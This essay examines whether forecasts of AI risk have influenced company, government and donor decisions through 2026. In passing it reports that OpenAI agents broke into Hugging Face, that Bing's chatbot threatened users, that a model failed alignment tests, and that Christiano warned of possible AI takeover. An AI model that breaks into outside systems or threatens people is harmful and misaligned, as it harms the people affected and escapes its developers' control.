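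Some influence may be hidden. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that its work has affected decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, but that most of the details are confidential. This may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it. According to AI Futures Project posts, one of its members testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. A hearing shows that politicians are paying attention, but it doesn't mean they have decided to act.

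The one decisive case in the table is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no control over any AI company. It had spent years on technical research into making AI safe. In 2023 it concluded that powerful AI would probably arrive before that research could succeed, and moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. It could act on its forecast immediately because it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

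### What came before the moves of 2026

Several governments and companies took or proposed action on AI in 2026. Forecasts, model tests and incidents all came before some of these decisions, but the order of events alone can't prove which of the three influenced them.

The clearest link is between a test and a company's decision. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, citing the model's failure to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI could see the failure in its own system, as companies could with the year 2000 bug. The delay presumably cost it sales, though it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

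An incident plainly prompted California's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, the state sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Forecasts could still matter in such a case, because the more publicly someone has predicted a harm, the harder it is for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If courts accept that reasoning, forecasts and liability would reinforce each other, as they did for the owner of the acid tanks.

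The median expert in LEAP's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order doesn't count toward that forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models. It was an export control, so officials did not need a new AI law.

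Forecasts played a more visible part in *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 28. In it, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about something that had not fully happened yet. But the break-in took place the same month, and many of the signers could see AI doing more of their own work, so they may have learned little from published forecasts.

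In November Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed a call for a slowdown in September. Forecasts alone can't explain the timing, because Amodei had been saying since 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. The year's incidents, test results, measurements of faster progress and growing public concern are more likely explanations. Amodei opposes a general pause. An adviser to President Trump called the plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to their own advantage.

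On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports his warning that AI may be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Of the government moves described here, his announcement is the most openly tied to a forecast. It has also required the least sacrifice so far. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks, but no country has yet agreed to it.

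A new measurement also prompted some of the autumn's gravest forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's estimate of faster progress led many people to move their forecasts earlier. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a report for the news site Defense One, covers experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Burnham spoke less than two weeks later. His staff may have been reacting to the measurement, the forecasts, the break-in or all of them.

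### Forecasts that speed up what they warn of

Some people who fear advanced AI also fear that predicting it speeds up its development. Anyone who believes that a technology will soon be immensely powerful has a reason to be careful with it, but also a reason to build it before a rival does.

The best evidence comes from the founding of the leading companies. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people predicting AI disaster, had helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The email is stronger evidence than this later remark,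 because Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed and may have made the remark partly to tease a critic.

The evidence about governments is weaker. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Five months later, a congressional commission on China recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The commission may have reached this view independently of the essay, and the government had not launched such a project by mid-2026.

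In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, which is now months away. It used this forecast to argue both for government testing of models for security risks and for building 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it was unlikely to come true and calls for a more precise one with intermediate steps.

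A stranger version of the worry is that AI systems might learn to misbehave from forecasts that they will. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario is one such forecast, explained in July 2025 why it was not concerned.

Forecasts have probably mattered less to the race since AI began to earn large sums. The rush of investment after 2022 followed the release of ChatGPT, which anybody could try, and companies can now point to customers when raising money for data centers. Sarma and colleagues treat this investment as a useful sign of what is coming, since investors are betting their own money. But the investment also helps bring about the systems it is taken to predict, because it pays for the computers needed to build them.

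Altman's argument in 2015 depended on the belief that nobody could stop AI. A more accurate estimate of when AI would arrive would not have countered it, but a credible forecast of what would happen if the leading developers all agreed to slow down might have.

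## Whether to spend more on forecasting AI risk

Philanthropists have paid for much of this forecasting, and in 2026 forecasters argued publicly about whether donors should stop funding it. A forecaster who had once ranked first on Manifold, a prediction site, started the argument. This critic estimated that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The critic saw no proof that the forecasting had improved any important decision.

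### The dispute over funding

The critic compared forecasting with other causes that the same donors support. Charities that hand out bed nets can estimate how many people they have saved from malaria, and animal welfare groups can count the hens that no longer live in cages, but forecasters have no comparable figure. The critic also noted that most of the money had gone to websites and tools, and argued that a donor who badly needed answers would have hired people to work on particular questions.

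In reply, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars, conceded that its panels had often underestimated AI progress and that forecasting research still had far less effect than hoped. But the chief executive said forecasts had informed important decisions, most of them confidential. The best public example concerns Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing tests, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. This is a real but modest effect, since paying for a new test is several steps away from taking a precaution.

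Neither side had the comparison that would settle the matter. The critic assumed that no visible results meant no results, but most think tanks would fail the same test. The chief executive counted influence as a benefit, though a forecast can also make a decision worse. One commenter feared that the institute had done this, because companies that trusted superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might weaken their safeguards. The chief executive replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and computer security risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

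The chief executive's job depends on donors finding forecasting useful, as acknowledged in the reply. The critic, a former champion forecaster, would gain status if forecasting mattered, so the criticism goes against the critic's own interest. The chief executive's conflict of interest is a good reason not to take the confidential examples on trust, though it doesn't make them false. The institute has shown details to its funders, but they also have a reason to believe they spent their money well. An auditor with no stake in the answer could check the examples by reading the same documents.

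Eva Vivalt, the economist who studied how officials weigh new evidence, works unpaid on a platform that collects forecasts of research results. In the discussion, she was confident that governments and organizations interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, but she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. She knew of no randomized trial of whether forecasts improve decisions and was working on one. In a simple trial, a grant-maker could have its staff write down each decision in advance, show a forecast to a random half of the staff, and count how many changed their minds.

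### A break-even sum

It's easy to calculate how useful forecasting would have to be. Suppose that donors spend $25 million a year on forecasts of AI risk, and that a success means improving one decision by $10 billion. The spending pays for itself if

yearly chance of success × $10 billion > $25 million

The chance must therefore be above 0.25% a year, or one in 400.

The expert panel's forecasts imply about a 15% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2031. If such a disaster did $100 billion of damage, a free precaution that cut the chance to 5% would reduce expected damage by $10 billion.

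The 0.25% is the weak part of the calculation because nobody has measured it. A forecast, like the engineer's warning about the acid tank, has to get through every step in a chain to succeed. If there are five steps and each has a 0.3 chance of success, the forecast succeeds 0.24% of the time and the donors roughly break even. If each step has a 0.2 chance, they get back about $3 million of their $25 million. At 0.4, they get back $102 million. Few people could say whether the chances are nearer 0.2 or 0.4.

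Donors can't quickly learn from experience whether the guess is right. If $25 million buys a 0.25% chance of such a success, the $100 million already spent had only about a 1% chance of producing one. Donors would almost certainly have seen no success by now, whether or not forecasting was worth funding. This weakens the critic's argument, but it also means no realistic record of failure could prove the defenders wrong.

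The critic distrusted any argument that multiplies a small chance by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small chances. The same calculation would justify spending $25 million on almost anything connected to a $10 billion decision. It also leaves out the chance that forecasts make the decision worse. If they have a 0.5% chance of improving it by $10 billion and a 0.3% chance of worsening it by as much, the expected gain is $20 million, which is less than the cost. Breaking even is also not enough if the money could do more elsewhere.

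Vivalt suggested asking what share of an organization's budget is informed by forecasts and how much they change that spending. If an agency spends $5 billion a year, and forecasts inform 5% of this and make that part 10% more effective, the gain is $25 million a year. These figures are invented, but an auditor could check the 5% and at least estimate the 10%, whereas nobody can check or estimate a one-in-400 chance of changing history.

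### From predictions to strategy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks forecasts go unused because almost nobody turns them into political strategy. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), he describes forecasters who publish detailed accounts of what AI may do and advocates who lobby for laws that hardly depend on those accounts. One of his examples is SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Leicht thinks its supporters should have foreseen that computing thresholds would become a less precise measure of danger.

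Leicht argues that advocates can make progress only in brief periods of attention, such as after the first major misuse of AI or the first widely noticed job losses. This resembles Kingdon's account of focusing events, in which a solution has to be ready before the event. He therefore wants each organization to bet on one prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first would form alliances with unions and draft measures to help displaced workers. If something else came first, the group might become nearly obsolete, but another group would have prepared for it.

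Leicht's advice would make accurate forecasts more valuable, because organizations would act on them. However, he gives little evidence that advocates could have foreseen the setbacks they suffered after 2023. He cites no forecast from that year that predicted them, so he may be judging with hindsight. His plan also requires political forecasts, but most AI forecasters study computing power and test scores.

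### Probabilities of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that estimates of extinction risk can't provide that justification. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid from physics and the record of smaller impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events or tested theory to use, so their probabilities, they argue, are guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

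Numbers can also give a false impression of agreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an optimistic figure would be about a thousandth of hers.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't show whom to believe about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each forecaster predicts a different set of events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score on a standard scoring rule. Somebody could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a lifetime without their track record revealing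 it.

The example makes the problem look harder than it has to be, because the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred and are given different events, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. That is still about six times as many as the tournament asked, and skill at forecasting rare accidents might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

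Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. She also values changes in a forecast over time. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. But countries have invaded their neighbors many times, so her example doesn't answer the objection that extinction by AI resembles nothing in the past.

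Stating numbers does make mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. A skeptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the skeptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. This contradicts the original estimates, which imply a risk of at most one in 10,000 after an attack. If the risk after an attack were any higher, the 1% chance of an attack would by itself put the overall risk above one in a million. Nobody could have caught the error if the skeptic had said only that the risk was small.

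A reader of the essay made a different objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident of either claim.

The cost-loss rule suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts most against expensive measures such as halting development. A precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1% makes sense on both the median superforecaster's figure of 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3%, so a government could adopt it without knowing which is right. A costlier measure that is worthwhile only above 1% makes sense on the expert's figure but not the superforecaster's, so the government would have to choose between guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates. They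 also accept forecasts of milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because these can be checked often enough to show who forecasts them well.

### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts without first deciding whose probability is right. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is, and agencies could prepare the same way for powerful AI that arrives early. On this view, a forecast is useful if it describes a plausible and serious situation that nobody has planned for.

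They also recommend tying forecasts to choices, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether she can change that. They would match the response to the kind of evidence. Security agencies should respond before a model's release, based on what it can do in tests. Help for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments need years to set up the insurance and training programs that would provide it.

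The researchers' summary calls for concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against using similar indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically, since AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. (Language models did most of the drafting, under the researchers' direction.) The two passages are consistent only if a trigger starts just a review. Officials may agree to a review more readily than to an automatic response, but those who don't want to act can hold the review and change nothing. Relief funds avoid this problem by deciding in advance what they will pay.

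Somebody must also be able to tell when AI has reached the trigger. METR's tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so they could not confirm that a system had completed a task that takes several weeks.

Sarma and colleagues recognize that a plan that works in many futures reduces the need to predict an exact date. They think better forecasting is valuable mainly because it can show officials what to watch and when to change course. They also admit that if the shortest timelines are right, much of the preparation they recommend would come too late.

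### Waiting for evidence

Officials who distrust both probabilities and scenarios may prefer to wait. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI risks for policymakers, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can keep the evidence from appearing. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn most about the effects that are easiest to measure, and a good record can mislead them. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil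 fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring nutrition labels is process. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban but is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce information. They list 15 process rules for AI, such as registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and Britain one each.

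Casper and colleagues direct part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper's group complains that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The two groups disagree less about policy than this dispute suggests, since Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. In 2025 most of Bommasani's group helped write a fuller set of proposals, which listed many of the authors' industry ties and acknowledged that companies had misused calls for evidence. Like Casper's group, they asked governments to encourage testing before release, require disclosure and monitor harms. Both groups therefore want governments to collect more evidence now, and the open question is whether a forecast can justify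 costly rules before that evidence is available.

California has moved a little toward counting forecasts as evidence. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he commissioned, counts modeling and simulations as evidence alongside empirical research and history, and draws on the fossil fuel industry's own forecasts. Its recommendations mostly concern process, and National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists transparency, adverse event reporting and adaptable thresholds. But the oil companies' forecasts rested on physics that outsiders could test, and no AI company has an equally well-tested way to forecast harm.

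### How far the climate analogy holds

Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years instead of decades. If those experts are right, governments can't wait 30 years for better forecasts, as they did for a narrower estimate of climate sensitivity. Even a project that needs five years to improve a forecast may finish too late. Forecasters also disagree widely over dates, which is another reason not to wait for them to agree.

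The number of actors is more encouraging. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so AI is closer to CFCs than to carbon dioxide in this respect. Regulators could reach these companies directly, although rivals in other countries might not follow. Many people assume that China would not, which is itself a forecast. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that many climate advocates long saw China as an obstacle, with good reason, yet it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. AI may or may not turn out the same way, but the assumption about China deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets because so much else depends on it.

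Companies' private knowledge probably matters more for AI than it did for climate. Exxon's climate projections were about as good as those of academics, who could measure the same air and oceans, but outsiders can't measure an AI model that a company hasn't released. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as records of who or what wrote the code, belong to the companies. A public forecaster may therefore be missing facts that the companies have, and training in good judgment would not supply them.

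Solar panels can replace a coal plant without depriving anyone of electricity. The most capable AI systems have no such substitute yet, and a company that delays releasing one loses sales and perhaps its lead. This makes AI a harder case than spray cans or present-day electricity. But customers want systems that follow instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to work on some kinds of safety. That reason is weaker for harms to people who aren't customers.

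Warning signs are harder to compare. AI has already produced visible incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and has failed safety tests, while early carbon dioxide emissions gave no such obvious warnings. But nobody knows whether small AI incidents will always precede a large one. The ozone hole appeared without a measured decline in ozone beforehand, and a government that relied on incidents alone would be assuming that AI won't cause serious harm with as little warning.

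### What the money could buy

The table uses evidence from earlier cases to compare more accurate forecasting with five other things a donor or government could pay for.

| Purchase | Obstacle it addresses | Evidence that it can change decisions |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecasts | People misjudge the risk | Strong for weather, weak for AI |
| Conditional forecasts | Nobody knows what a measure would achieve | Estimates of the benefits of removing lead from petrol |
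| Measurement | Nobody knows what current systems can do | Safety tests that stopped the release of an OpenAI model |
| Disclosure | Companies know more than regulators | Little direct evidence |
| Triggers and if-then commitments | Officials or companies hesitate when the time comes | Early relief payments, Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 |
| Capacity to respond | No workable measure is ready | CFC substitutes |

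The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. If that happens soon, paying people to refine general forecasts now is a poor investment, and choosing the right questions will matter more. The institute has tested a method for choosing them. Experts name events that would change their estimate of long-term risk, and a calculation ranks the events by how informative they would be. A donor could also ask who will use a forecast, when that person must decide, and what estimate would change the decision.

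The chief executive thinks conditional forecasts, such as how much a safeguard would reduce computer attacks, are often the most helpful to decision-makers. These forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be calm, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or alarming, with a 10% risk, and that a pause in AI development would halve the risk in either case. Suppose also that governments would pause in 80% of alarming worlds and 10% of calm ones. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then give a 4.5% risk of catastrophe if governments pause and 2.6% if they don't. The pause would look harmful, even though it halves the risk, because governments pause mostly in alarming worlds.

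Forecasters can avoid the trap by imagining that governments decide by tossing a coin, but they can still score only the forecast for the policy that governments adopt. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that climate modelers can project emissions without any climate policy, but that it isn't clear what a world without AI precautions would look like, because AI companies make their products more controllable for commercial reasons. This is less of a problem when forecasting a narrow question about one safeguard than when forecasting the overall risk of extinction.

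Money for measurement would go to people who test what AI systems can do. There is a good case for giving this work priority, because test results have already changed what companies did, and forecasts and triggers both depend on those results. The funding also has to keep the testers independent of AI companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend sustained funding for evaluators outside the companies, since a test funded by a one-time grant may soon be obsolete.

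Disclosure depends more on laws than on money, though donors can pay people to draft the laws and study their results. Voluntary reports tend to include what makes a company look good. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff could later use the documents in court. Requiring companies to record and report risks would reduce the advantage of staying silent. Outside researchers need protection too, because testing a model's safeguards often breaks the company's terms of service, which can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

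An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a certain precaution if a test shows that an AI model has a certain ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until its safeguards pass an outside test. People who expect this ability next year and people who expect it in 2050 can agree on the same promise without settling whose forecast is right. But the practice is young, and a press release about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

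In the threshold experiments, groups cooperated best when they knew exactly where disaster began. Negotiators can set an exact test score as the trigger for an if-then commitment, even if they don't know where the real danger starts. But passing that score brings no automatic loss, so a company that breaks its promise suffers only if somebody punishes it. Companies can also rewrite promises they made only to themselves. Money spent on an if-then commitment should therefore go partly to outside testers and to lawyers who can write it into a contract or a law.

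Capacity to respond is the most expensive item and depends least on any forecast. It includes secure software, officials who understand AI systems, and unemployment insurance that can expand quickly. Better computer security would be useful even if AI progress stopped. Philanthropy can't pay for most of this, but it can help officials prepare. One forecasting group held a competition that gave entrants five AI forecasts and a four-page template modeled on the advice political leaders receive. It drew 29 proposals. The organizer reasoned that an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation can't use a long survey of risks. For $25 million a year, a donor could employ 100 specialists at $250,000 each to test models, draft laws and prepare this kind of short advice before the next incident.
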